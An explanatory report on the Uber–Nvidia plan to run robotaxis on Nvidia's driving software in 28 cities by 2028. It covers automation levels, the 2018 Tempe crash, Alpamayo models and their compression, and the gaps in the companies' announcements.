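# The Uber–Nvidia plan for robotaxis in 28 cities by 2028

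## Robotaxis, levels of automation and the two companies

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and is meant to run without a human driver. The ride-hailing company Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to offer rides through Uber's app in robotaxis that run entirely on Nvidia's driving software, starting in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027. They want driverless cars in 28 cities across North America, Europe, Australia and Asia by 2028, according to the announcement Uber (2026) published in March.

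Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates roughly 4,000 robotaxis in more than a dozen metropolitan areas, as Maxwell (2026) reported in November in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*. Software can therefore already drive a taxi, but it is an open question whether Uber and Nvidia can operate robotaxis in 28 cities by 2028. Judging their plan requires some terms that the industry uses rather loosely.

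### Who is driving

The usual scale has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for vehicles. The levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work. That work includes driving, which means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what is there. It also includes the "fallback", which is what has to happen when a component fails or the car reaches conditions it cannot handle.

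| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

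Most of the confusion in public discussion is between Level 2 and Level 4, because they can look identical from the back seat. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* uses traffic jam assist as its example of Level 2. In a freeway jam, the car keeps its lane and its distance by itself, but the driver has to monitor the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning. The system recognises only some of what can happen on a road, so if the driver looks away, a hazard may go unnoticed.

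At Level 4 the person inside no longer has that job and, as a passenger, may sleep. The car has to deal with a serious fault itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car with such a fault in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help.

SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could establish a car's level, and leaves the manufacturer to assign it according to what it designed the system to do. "Level 4" in a press release therefore describes what a company is trying to build, not how well the car drives.

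A car's level of automation also means little without its operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to drive itself. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A car that works only inside a military base, in daylight, below 25 mph, can meet it too. A company could truthfully claim Level 4 service in a city where its cars cover only a few square miles of dry, well-mapped streets, so a count of 28 cities doesn't show how much of each city the cars will cover.

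Developers usually begin with a safety operator, a trained person in the car who watches the system and can take control. Uber and Nvidia plan an operator-led period in each city before the cars go driverless. In practice this looks like Level 2, with software driving and a human supervising. SAE International still counts such a test car as Level 4 if the manufacturer designed it for Level 4, and says it is incorrect to label it Level 2. Because a Level 4 car may still have an operator, anyone checking when the companies plan to remove operators can look for dates that refer to "driverless" service.

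A driverless car may still get help from a person in an office. In remote assistance, that person advises the car, which keeps doing all the driving. For instance, if the car stops in front of a large object, an assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, a distant human steers or brakes, and SAE International does not count this as automation. A system that sometimes needs a remote human to perform the fallback is Level 3.

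Nvidia used the phrase "Level 4-ready" in its results for the quarter to October 2025 to describe the network it was planning with Uber. SAE International defines no such category, and it rejects qualified levels such as "partial" Level 4 because they blur the meaning of the scale. A Level 4-ready car has the sensors and computers for Level 4 but may not yet have software that drives it at that level, and its owner may still have to watch the road constantly.

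### How driving software works

Driving software turns sensor readings into steering and braking. The older approach splits this job into a sequence of modules, each passing its output to the next. A perception module finds and labels the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where each one will go, and a planning module picks a path that avoids them. Engineers can build and test each module separately.

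On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most detailed public accounts of an automated driving system going wrong and includes a timeline of what the software computed.

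The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the label kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It was never "pedestrian", because the design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and had to start predicting her path again. It assumed that an "other" was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle with some tracking history would continue along its lane, and it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

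With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that she was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the car could not avoid her within the braking limits the engineers had set, and in that case it was designed only to sound a warning and slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

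The sensors had worked, but the software mishandled their output. A module that had followed a moving object for several seconds passed on a new label and discarded the record of the object's movement. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

The alternative is to train a single neural network "end to end". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and training means adjusting them until the output is right. For driving, engineers feed in recorded video from many human-driven trips, compare the path the network plans with the one the human took, and adjust the values to reduce the difference. Engineers don't write rules about where bicycles go, and the network can plan a path without first assigning a label to each object.

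A single network's mistakes are harder to trace than those of a modular system. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to the tenth of a second because the car's modules had logged their labels and predicted paths. A single network has no such intermediate conclusions to log unless its designers train it to produce some. Developers can also mix the approaches, for example by letting a network propose a path that separately written checks can reject.

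An end-to-end network has another weakness, which is that it learns least about whatever its recordings seldom contain. Engineers call this the long tail: the many driving situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles. It will meet one or another of them every 100 miles on average, yet a million miles of recordings will hold about one example of each. Uber and Nvidia give unpredictable construction zones and erratic pedestrians as their examples. (The Tempe crash looks like a long-tail event but probably wasn't one. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they routinely came across jaywalkers.)

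Nvidia's main answer to the long tail is Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and output text and a movement plan. These models are meant to help in unusual situations, such as when a road worker holds up a stop sign under a green traffic light. A network trained only to copy human drivers may have seen too few examples of this to respond correctly. A vision-language-action model also draws on what it learned from text and pictures outside its driving recordings. It might write "stop, because a worker is holding back traffic" and plan a path that brakes to a halt. This general knowledge is meant to fill gaps in the driving data, but whether it does needs to be tested, because a model could write a sensible sentence that has no effect on the path it plans.

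Such models also tend to be large, which can make them too slow for a moving car. One way around this is distillation, in which engineers run a large "teacher" model on a collection of driving scenes and train a small "student" model to imitate its output. If the teacher's plan for a double-parked van is to slow down, wait for a gap and move out by a metre, the student learns to produce nearly the same plan from the same video with far less computing. The student can still perform worse than the teacher, and a good average score can hide poor imitation in the rare scenes that the large model was meant to handle.

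### What Nvidia sells and what Uber does

Nvidia sells carmakers the computers that run driving software. It also offers them DRIVE Hyperion, a reference design that specifies which computers and sensors to build into a vehicle and how they fit together. The Uber fleet is to use DRIVE AV, Nvidia's complete driving software. Supplying this software makes Nvidia responsible for much more than supplying chips does.

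Cars bring in only a small share of Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter to October 2025, its automotive business earned $592 million out of total revenue of $57.0 billion, or about 1%. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, of which data centres brought in $89.0 billion. Nvidia can therefore easily afford years of losses on the robotaxi plan, but it could also drop the plan without much damage to its finances.

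Uber runs an app that mostly connects passengers with drivers who use their own cars, and it counts more than 72 billion trips since it started. In the Nvidia plan, Uber contributes its network of riders and its experience running a ride service, but it does not supply the driving software.

Uber once meant to build that software itself. In 2015 it set up a self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, based in Pittsburgh, and by early 2018 the unit employed more than 1,000 people. In December 2016 Uber put automated cars on the streets of San Francisco without the necessary state permits, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered them off the road about a week later. Maxwell recounts that Google also sued over trade secrets, in a case centred on Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo executive.

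The software's errors contributed to the death in Tempe, but the car also had a safety operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB found that for about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". A few months before the death, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It seldom checked the video of its operators, had no dedicated safety manager, and switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

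The operator had already completed that route 73 times with the software in charge. People tend to stop watching a machine that nearly always works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Any service that relies on safety operators runs the same risk, which may well grow as the software improves and leaves the operator less to do.

Uber halted its road tests after the crash and resumed them that December, at first on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and to invest $400 million in the company (Aurora, 2020). The sale closed in January 2021 (Uber, 2021). According to WABE's *After Once Touting Self-Driving Cars, Uber Sells Unit*, Uber had by then invested billions of dollars in self-driving and planned to outsource the expense.

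*Uber, Nvidia plan robotaxi rollout in 28 cities starting next year* (Sriram, 2026) describes Uber's strategy as partnering with companies across the industry instead of building the technology itself. By 2026, robotaxis from several developers were picking up Uber passengers, including Waymo's in Atlanta and Austin and Avride's in Dallas, according to Smart Cities Dive.

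## What Uber and Nvidia announced from January 2025 to March 2026

Uber and Nvidia developed the 28-city plan over fourteen months, starting with an agreement to share data. In January 2025, at the CES electronics show, Nvidia (2025) launched Cosmos, a platform whose neural networks generate video of plausible physical scenes for training robots and self-driving cars, and listed Uber among its first adopters. Uber (2025) announced that the companies would look to use data from the millions of trips on its app each day with Cosmos and DGX Cloud, Nvidia's online computing service.

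According to Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025), Uber agreed to offer some of its driving data to help improve Nvidia's AI models and its chip technology for carmakers. The data's usefulness probably depends on whether it includes video. Records of trip routes and durations can show where traffic is slow, but an end-to-end network learns to drive from camera footage. Under the March 2026 plan, work in each city begins with dedicated data-collection cars, which suggests that Uber's ordinary trip records were not enough.

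### The 100,000-vehicle target

Uber and Nvidia extended their partnership to cars on 28 October 2025. In a text published in Electronic Specifier's *NVIDIA & Uber make the world robotaxi-ready*, Nvidia offered to help Uber expand its worldwide fleet of self-driving cars to 100,000 "over time, starting in 2027". Nvidia gave no date for reaching 100,000, and Bloomberg likewise reported that Uber wants to have the fleet "eventually".

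Some coverage turned this into a promise of 100,000 robotaxis by 2027. Kumaresan's *Nvidia, Uber Partner To Roll Out 100,000 Robotaxis Starting 2027* is worded correctly in the headline but not in the summary beneath it. The one large vehicle order that Uber disclosed that day makes the 2027 reading implausible. Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Jeep and Peugeot, was to be among the first to deliver, with at least 5,000 cars. Transport Topics' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis* reported that Stellantis was aiming to start production in 2028.

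A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis would be about 25 times the size of Waymo's today but would carry a small part of Uber's trips. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that the company handles about 300 million trips a week and that each robotaxi on its app often makes somewhere from the mid-20s to the low 30s in trips a day. At 28 trips a day each, 100,000 cars would make just under 20 million trips a week, or 6% to 7% of Uber's total.

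The October target is also less specific than the March plan about whose software will drive the cars. Nvidia said that it and "other Uber ecosystem partners" would develop the vehicles using Nvidia DRIVE, a brand that covers both its in-car computers and its software. A car with an Nvidia computer and another company's driving software could therefore count towards the 100,000. Nvidia also called the planned network "level 4-ready", which does not specify when the cars will drive themselves. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, was more definite at a press briefing, where she described a partnership "to build and deploy a worldwide fleet of Uber robotaxis", according to GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream*.

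The companies also said in October that they were developing a joint "data factory" built on Cosmos. Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* later described it as a way to search the fleet's driving data for rare scenarios. Cosmos can then generate variations of a recorded event with different weather, lighting or traffic, so one unusual encounter at a junction yields many training examples. The data factory is meant to address the long tail, and it goes further than the January agreement because it relies on recordings of actual driving. In September 2026, Nvidia still said the companies were building it.

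A week after the October announcement, on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Khosrowshahi for the timeline of the 100,000 vehicles and who would own them. Khosrowshahi gave no date, so the 100,000 is best treated as an aspiration. He said he expected the Stellantis order to grow well beyond 5,000, and described a future ten years away in which every new car sold is Level 4-ready. He was a little more specific about ownership, saying that Uber could spend its own money early on to establish what a fleet earns, and that investment funds would later own the cars, much as property trusts own hotels.

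Uber told investors it expected to have robotaxis from its various partners in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. It also listed Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area among its markets for 2026 and 2027. Both were already on Uber's list four months before the March announcement, which added that Nvidia's software would drive the cars there.

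### CES 2026 and the March releases

At CES in January 2026, Uber showed a robotaxi made by the electric-car company Lucid that runs on software from Nuro, a self-driving developer. Nvidia supplies the car's computer, so it is easy to confuse with the Nvidia fleet. Uber and Lucid began testing it in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel in November, Moon (2026) reported in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Those tests are little evidence of whether Nvidia's own software, DRIVE AV, can drive with nobody at the wheel. Nvidia presented Alpamayo in January 2026 and put it at the centre of the Uber plan two months later.

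Uber and Nvidia announced the plan on 16 March 2026, during Nvidia's GTC conference, in two releases. Uber published a joint release, and Nvidia (2026) published a longer one about several carmakers and products, with two paragraphs on the Uber plan.

Uber described a fleet that is "entirely NVIDIA software-driven", and Nvidia specified its DRIVE AV software. Cars that run on other software, such as Nuro's, don't count towards this plan even if they have Nvidia computers.

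The releases are much vaguer about the cars. Uber referred to a "growing roster of automaker partners" but named none. Nvidia said BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan were building Level 4-ready vehicles on its DRIVE Hyperion design, but did not say any of them would supply the Uber fleet. Nissan's cars are due to use software from Wayve, a British start-up, so as described they would not qualify for an all-Nvidia fleet.

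The companies named only two of the 28 cities, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and gave only the continents for the other 26. Uber said San Francisco, but Nvidia said the "San Francisco Bay Area", which also includes San Jose, Oakland and dozens of smaller places. A service limited to the suburbs of Silicon Valley would therefore fit Nvidia's description but not Uber's.

Nvidia's release has "28 markets" in its summary and "28 cities and four continents" further down. Nvidia almost certainly used the words loosely to mean the same thing, though a market could be a whole country, which would make the plan far more ambitious. Khosrowshahi also switched between the words on the August 2026 call, forecasting 15 "cities" by the end of the year in one answer and 15 "markets" in another. He said on the same call that buying the delivery company Delivery Hero would bring Uber to nearly 100 markets,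 by which he probably meant countries, but he described the Nvidia plan as covering "28 different cities".

The announcements are less clear about what has to happen in a city for it to count. Uber's release sets out three phases: data collection, an "operator-led launch" and then fully driverless service. Uber calls the second phase a "launch", so the companies could keep their promise for the first half of 2027 with a safety operator in every car. Uber's version of the 2028 goal is stricter, referring to "28 cities with driverless operations". Nvidia's version mentions only a fleet of autonomous vehicles across 28 cities. Uber's count of "live" cities includes those where the cars still have operators.

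"By 2028" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means before 2028 begins. If Los Angeles and San Francisco opened at the end of June 2027, Nvidia would have six months to open the other 26 cities, or more than four a month. If the phrase means by the end of 2028, Nvidia would have eighteen months and would need to open about three every two months.

The second reading is more likely, judging by how Uber has used similar wording. In Uber's results of 4 November 2026, Khosrowshahi forecast about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on the platform by the end of the year and more than 2,000 "by 2027", according to the French version quoted in ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). If "by 2027" meant the start of 2027, he would have given two different numbers for the same date, so he must have meant during 2027 or by the end of it. However, a translation is imperfect evidence for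 how Uber uses an English phrase.

Even the slower schedule is demanding. In August 2026 Uber had robotaxis in seven cities and expected to reach 15 by the end of the year, or about three new cities every two months. It was relying on several developers, including Nuro, Wayve, Baidu and Amazon's Zoox. Nvidia would have to keep up roughly the same pace for a year and a half with only its own software.

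Neither March release includes a vehicle count. The only "100,000" in Nvidia's text is the number of developers who had downloaded Alpamayo. But Observer-Reporter's *Uber Shares Surge on Landmark 28-City Robotaxi Deal with Nvidia* (2026), an article from an outside supplier whose accuracy the site does not guarantee, describes a plan for 100,000 robotaxis across 28 cities by 2028. The article combines the October target, which had no date, with the March deadline. Its version of the plan would require an average of about 3,600 cars per city, nearly as many as Waymo's entire present fleet.

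Nvidia's release ends with a disclaimer that its statements "should not be interpreted as a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", that the timing remains at its "sole discretion", and that it accepts no liability for delay or failure to deliver. The same paragraph appears under Nvidia's June 2026 release about robotaxis in Taiwan and elsewhere, so it is standard language and not a sign of special doubts about the Uber plan. A private contract between the companies might contain firmer terms, but the 2027 and 2028 dates in the public statements are forecasts that Nvidia can change at any time.

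### Later statements and remaining gaps

By early December 2026, the companies had filled in few of the details they left out in March.

| Detail | In the March 2026 releases | Disclosed since |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Nvidia-driven cars | No | No |
| Car model | No | One likely candidate, the Mercedes-Benz S-Class |
| The other 26 cities | Continents only | No |
| Owner of the cars | No | No |
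| Price of a car or a ride | No | No |

The S-Class is a candidate because of a project list Nvidia published in September 2026. Most of Uber's robotaxi projects on that list rely on another company's driving software. The Mercedes-Benz project combines Uber, a named car and "full-stack NVIDIA DRIVE AV L4 software", which is what the March plan calls for. But Nvidia did not link the car to Los Angeles, San Francisco or any other city, and it described the work vaguely, as developing a "robotaxi ecosystem". Stellantis appears on the same list as a partner of Uber and Wayve, so its 5,000 cars may not belong to the all-Nvidia fleet.

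Munich may not be one of the missing cities. Nvidia announced in June that Uber would start a robotaxi programme there later in the year using DRIVE Hyperion, but the driving software comes from another developer, Autobrains, and Nvidia did not mention the 28-city plan in that release.

Khosrowshahi restated the plan on the August call, after an analyst asked which milestones to watch over the next 12 months. He expected the Nvidia cars to be in Los Angeles and San Francisco "in 2027" and in 28 cities by 2028. In March the companies had promised to reach those first two cities in the first half of 2027. He was speaking off the cuff and may have just shortened the date, and neither company has announced a delay. But his wording would allow a launch as late as December 2027, six months after the March deadline.

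A change in Nvidia's wording could matter more. In September it wrote that Uber was scaling its DRIVE Hyperion fleet, "with plans to reach 28 cities by 2028". Several developers put their own software on DRIVE Hyperion cars. Read literally, this means Uber could count a city where the cars run software from Wayve or Autobrains, which is a far easier target than 28 cities on Nvidia's software. The wording may just be careless drafting in a promotional blog post. A month earlier, Khosrowshahi had tied the 28 cities to Nvidia, which he listed as a partner in its own right alongside companies such as Rivian that are developing their own software. Anyone checking the plan in 2028 will need to know whose software is running in each city.

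Uber's November forecast implies a rough upper limit on the initial size of the Nvidia fleet. Uber expects to have about 700 fully autonomous cars at the end of 2026 and a little over 2,000 a year later, an increase of roughly 1,300. That increase covers every partner, including Nuro and Wayve, so the Nvidia cars in Los Angeles and San Francisco would be only part of it. The forecast may exclude cars that still carry a safety operator, in which case Nvidia could have more cars on the road than this limit.

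## The computers, sensors and driving software in the car

Nvidia's system for Uber's robotaxis has four layers. Three are in the car: the hardware, the operating and safety software, and the software that decides how to drive. The fourth consists of training and simulation tools in data centres, which engineers use to build the driving software and test it before putting it in a car.

Nvidia itself usually talks about "three computers". On its page about Halos, its safety system for automated cars, Nvidia (2026) lists them as DGX for training, Omniverse with Cosmos for simulation, and AGX in the car. These are two ways of dividing up the same system. Everything in the car sits on or around the AGX computer, and the data-centre layer covers the other two. ("Computer" is a loose word here. DGX is a line of servers, but Omniverse and Cosmos are software.)

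| Layer | What it contains | Nvidia's "computer" | Who works with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the car | DRIVE Hyperion: sensors, DRIVE AGX Thor computers, networking | Car | Carmakers |
| Operating and safety software | DriveOS (the operating system) and Halos | Car | Carmakers and developers of driving software |
| Driving software | DRIVE AV, or another company's software | Car | Nvidia for the Uber fleet, other developers for theirs |
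| Training and simulation | Large Alpamayo models, Cosmos, tools that rebuild recorded streets and simulate drives | Training and simulation | Engineers at Nvidia and at companies that use its tools |

Uber contributes only to the data-centre layer, through the joint data factory. Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that carmakers can pair Hyperion with Nvidia's driving software or their own, so the software that decides when a "Hyperion car" brakes may not be Nvidia's.

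### Sensors and computers

Nvidia announced Hyperion 10, the version of the design with two Thor computers, in October 2025. The design includes 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. The cameras capture colour and fine detail, and are the only sensors that can detect whether a traffic light is red or green. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works better than cameras in darkness, rain and fog. Lidar scans with laser pulses to produce a precise three-dimensional outline of nearby objects. Ultrasonic sensors cover the last few metres around the car and are mostly useful for parking.

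The published Alpamayo models take in only camera video, the car's recent motion and text such as navigation instructions, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the model family that the company last updated in August. Radar and lidar can therefore help only through other software in the car, such as a separate check that brakes for an obstacle the model missed.

Overlapping sensors help a Level 4 car stay in control long enough to stop safely after a fault. If a forward camera fails, radar and lidar can still detect a lorry ahead, but they can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so the car should probably pull over instead of finishing the trip. Hyperion 10 has only one lidar, so if it fails, the car must rely on cameras and radar.

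The car has two Thor computers, so in principle one can stop the car if the other fails. In practice, this depends on details that a parts list doesn't show, such as whether each computer has its own power supply and its own connection to the brakes and steering. The carmaker handles much of this, so two cars built on the same Hyperion design could respond differently to the same fault.

Each Thor has 64 GB of memory and a top speed of 2,000 teraflops, or two quadrillion calculations a second. That speed applies to numbers stored in four bits, which can take only 16 different values. To approach it, engineers have to round a neural network's values that coarsely, a step known as quantization, which can make the network less accurate. If either of two Thors has to be able to stop the car alone, the software needed for stopping must fit on one, so the pair can't simply be treated as one computer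 with twice the speed.

### Getting Alpamayo into the car

Alpamayo 2 Super, the largest model in the family, has 34 billion parameters. With video from seven cameras, it needed about 76 GB of memory on one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, more than a Thor has. Storing the parameters at lower precision, known as quantization, would shrink the model enough to fit, but a model of that size would still be slow.

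Nvidia therefore treats the large models as teachers, which developers can distil into a smaller student model in two ways. In output supervision, the student learns to imitate the teacher's planned paths and its short written explanations of them. In feature supervision, the student learns to match numerical values inside the teacher, which carry more information than its outputs about how it processed the scene. Engineers then quantize the student and install it on Thor.

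Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model designed to run on Thor in real time. It is one-seventeenth the size of Alpamayo 2 Super. In August, all the Alpamayo models Nvidia had published were data-centre models, and the company's fact sheet, now out of date on this point, listed "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" as a common error.

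Alpamayo 2 Edge also saves computing by writing an explanation only when the situation calls for one. On an empty, straight road, it can go directly to planning a path. This is sensible, but it adds a new way to fail, because the model has to detect that a scene is unusual before reasoning about it. Many rare scenes look routine for the first second or two.

According to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's page, the model running on Thor takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a planned path. Nvidia designed the model to run ten times a second, or once every 100 milliseconds, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's October conference in Berlin. Both figures can be right if the computer starts on the next plan before finishing the last, or if the longer delay applies only when the model also writes an explanation.

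Uber's cars may not use the models Nvidia publishes. Nvidia announced on 1 December that Alpamayo 2 Edge would extend to farm, construction, mining and logistics vehicles, so it is a general component for developers. The Uber fleet could use Alpamayo 2 Edge, a larger student model or something Nvidia hasn't released.

### The 99-millisecond test

The best-documented timing comes from an earlier model. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) reports a delay of 99 milliseconds and a successful test drive in city traffic. These are separate measurements, though people often quote them together. The team measured the delay on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, not on Thor.

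| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the camera images | 3.43 ms |
| Processing the images and route information | 16.54 ms |
| Writing an explanation of 40 tokens | 70 ms |
| Working out the path | 8.75 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

The explanation takes up about 70% of the total time, and the same system without it needs only 29 milliseconds. Each token, which is a word or part of a word, takes 1.75 milliseconds, so an explanation of 60 tokens would push the total to about 134. Wang and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, which leaves almost no time for a longer explanation. They saved a lot of time by having a separate part of the network produce the path as a whole. When the model wrote out the path token by token, like text, the total rose to 312 milliseconds.

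At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, or 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds. In the 160 to 190 milliseconds given on Nvidia's page for Alpamayo 2 Edge, it would travel 2.2 to 2.6 metres. Over that distance the car keeps following its previous plan, which covers the next 6.4 seconds. If a child steps out from behind a van, the car will travel at least that far before it has a plan that accounts for the child, and the brakes also need time to act. The computing delay is still short compared with the reaction time of a human driver, who typically takes a second or more to brake for something unexpected.

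The model in the timing test was probably small. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) timed the later Alpamayo 1.5, which has about ten billion parameters, and found that each token took 27.4 milliseconds, nearly 16 times as long as in the timing test. Different hardware and software may explain part of the gap. But several experiments in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper used a version with only half a billion parameters, and a model of around that size would fit the 99 milliseconds much better than the ten-billion-parameter model Nvidia later released under the same name.

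Wang and colleagues put the model in a test vehicle and drove it in urban traffic, where they say it handled complex situations without human intervention. In their one illustrated example, the car slows for a red light at an intersection, waits, and turns when the light goes green, while the model writes a short explanation. They don't give the mileage, number of drives or model size in their account of the test.

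"No intervention" means very little without a mileage. If the car drove 100 miles without intervention, it could still plausibly need a human about once every 33 miles, by the usual statistical rule for events that haven't happened yet. A robotaxi in full-time service would cover 33 miles in a few hours. The test shows that the model can control a real car in traffic, which many research models never get to do, but it is very weak evidence about whether the car could go without a safety operator.

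### What a smaller model loses

Kim and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST and the electronics company LG Innotek, studied how much of Alpamayo 1.5 they could remove by pruning, which cuts parts of a network that seem to contribute little. Pruning addresses the same problem as distillation, fitting a driving model into a car, but doesn't involve training a new student model.

Kim and colleagues scored each part of the model by estimating how much worse the model would do without it. They did this once for writing explanations and once for planning paths, using 100 short driving recordings. The two rankings mostly agreed in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers of computation and diverged in the later ones. Some parts matter a lot for one task and little for the other, so pruning with only one ranking damages the other ability. The researchers therefore kept any part that ranked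 high in either list.

They then measured the pruned models' path error by having each model propose six paths and taking the average distance between the best one and the path the human driver took. They also asked the models questions about driving scenes and ran them in simulation, scoring them on progress along the route, with penalties for leaving the road or causing a collision. The table compares their method with Týr-the-Pruner, an existing technique for language models.

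| Version of Alpamayo 1.5 | Path error, general clips | Path error, unusual clips | Score on driving questions | Simulation score, 100 hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.84 m | 1.00 m | 73.2 | 0.510 |
| 24% removed, their method | 0.95 m | 1.12 m | 68.8 | 0.595 |
| 24% removed, Týr-the-Pruner | 0.95 m | 1.18 m | 34.2 | 0.586 |
| 30% removed, their method | 1.24 m | 1.42 m | 47.4 | 0.651 |
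| 30% removed, Týr-the-Pruner | 2.05 m | 2.17 m | 6.2 | 0.614 |

With 24% removed, the two methods have the same path error on general clips, but Týr-the-Pruner does somewhat worse on unusual clips and far worse on the questions. Its score of 34.2 is below the 37.6 a model would get by answering "yes" to everything. In one scene, the model it pruned reported no traffic light, while the model pruned by the other method correctly reported a green one. A developer who checked only the average path error would have judged the two models equally good.

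The losses also grow quickly. When the share removed rises from 24% to 30%, the better method's path error on general clips rises from 13% to 47% above the complete model's, and its score on the questions falls by almost a third.

In simulation, every pruned model in the table did better than the complete one, including the model that scored 6.2 on the questions. Chance may explain some of this, since there were only 100 hard scenes. But it seems unlikely that losing the ability to describe the road makes a model drive better, so the simulation score probably doesn't reflect this kind of damage. Anyone judging a compressed model for Uber's cars would want to see the results of all these tests.

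Pruning made planning only modestly faster. Kim and colleagues' most aggressive version removed 39.4% of all parameters, including nearly 94% of one type of component in the part that plans the path. Path errors hardly changed from the 24% version. Peak memory fell from 22.5 to 14.3 GiB, and the time for a full plan fell from 1.34 to 0.98 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in 0.98 seconds. To produce a plan every 100 milliseconds, finishing each before starting the next, a model would need to be about ten times faster. This is presumably why Nvidia built a two-billion-parameter model for Thor instead of pruning the ten-billion-parameter one.

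These results don't measure the losses in Nvidia's own student models. Kim and colleagues did no further training after pruning, and such training usually recovers some of what a network has lost. But going from 34 billion parameters to two billion is a much bigger reduction than any they tried. They also found that the patterns behind their method largely hold in Alpamayo 2 Edge, so even the small model seems to use partly different components for explaining and driving.

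### DRIVE AV on the road

Nvidia's complete driving software, DRIVE AV, has so far been used mainly in Mercedes-Benz cars whose drivers have to supervise it. The Mercedes CLA was to feature the full software, according to Built In's *Nvidia's Alpamayo Could Usher in a New Era of Thinking Machines*. The two companies jointly developed MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which can drive from one address to another through a city while the driver watches. In October, Mercedes expected German approval for this city driving soon, 凤凰网科技 reported. Jörg Burzer, the carmaker's technology chief, called the system Mercedes's first of its kind "for the western world", according to Zurvas (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*.

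This is Level 2, and it is easy to read too much into a good record at that level. If the software misjudges a gap and the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the trip looks like a success for the software unless someone counts the intervention. Supervised driving is still useful to Nvidia, because each time a driver takes over, the car can record an example of something the software may have got wrong. For Uber, the most important evidence would be how far the cars can go between errors that a human had to correct, in the cities and conditions where they are meant to carry passengers. Under the March plan, the period with safety operators in Los Angeles and San Francisco should produce that evidence.

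Mercedes and Nvidia also want to build Level 4 "robolimousines". They extended their partnership on 16 October, aiming for "safe highly automated driving in the next decade". That timescale is long, given that the Mercedes S-Class is the most likely known candidate for Uber's fleet and the first deadline is little more than eight months away. However, the phrase may just mean the coming ten years, which would include 2027.

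At the Berlin conference in October, Nvidia called the driving software it offers carmakers the "Alpamayo Stack", although it had told readers in a fact sheet two months earlier not to describe Alpamayo as its self-driving software. The Alpamayo Stack is probably DRIVE AV under a new name, or its successor, because it fills the same place above Hyperion and Halos. Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, has chosen the Alpamayo Stack and will work with Nvidia to adapt it to European roads, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027. If the software needs similar adaptation for each region, the Uber–Nvidia plan will require a lot of it, because the plan covers four continents.

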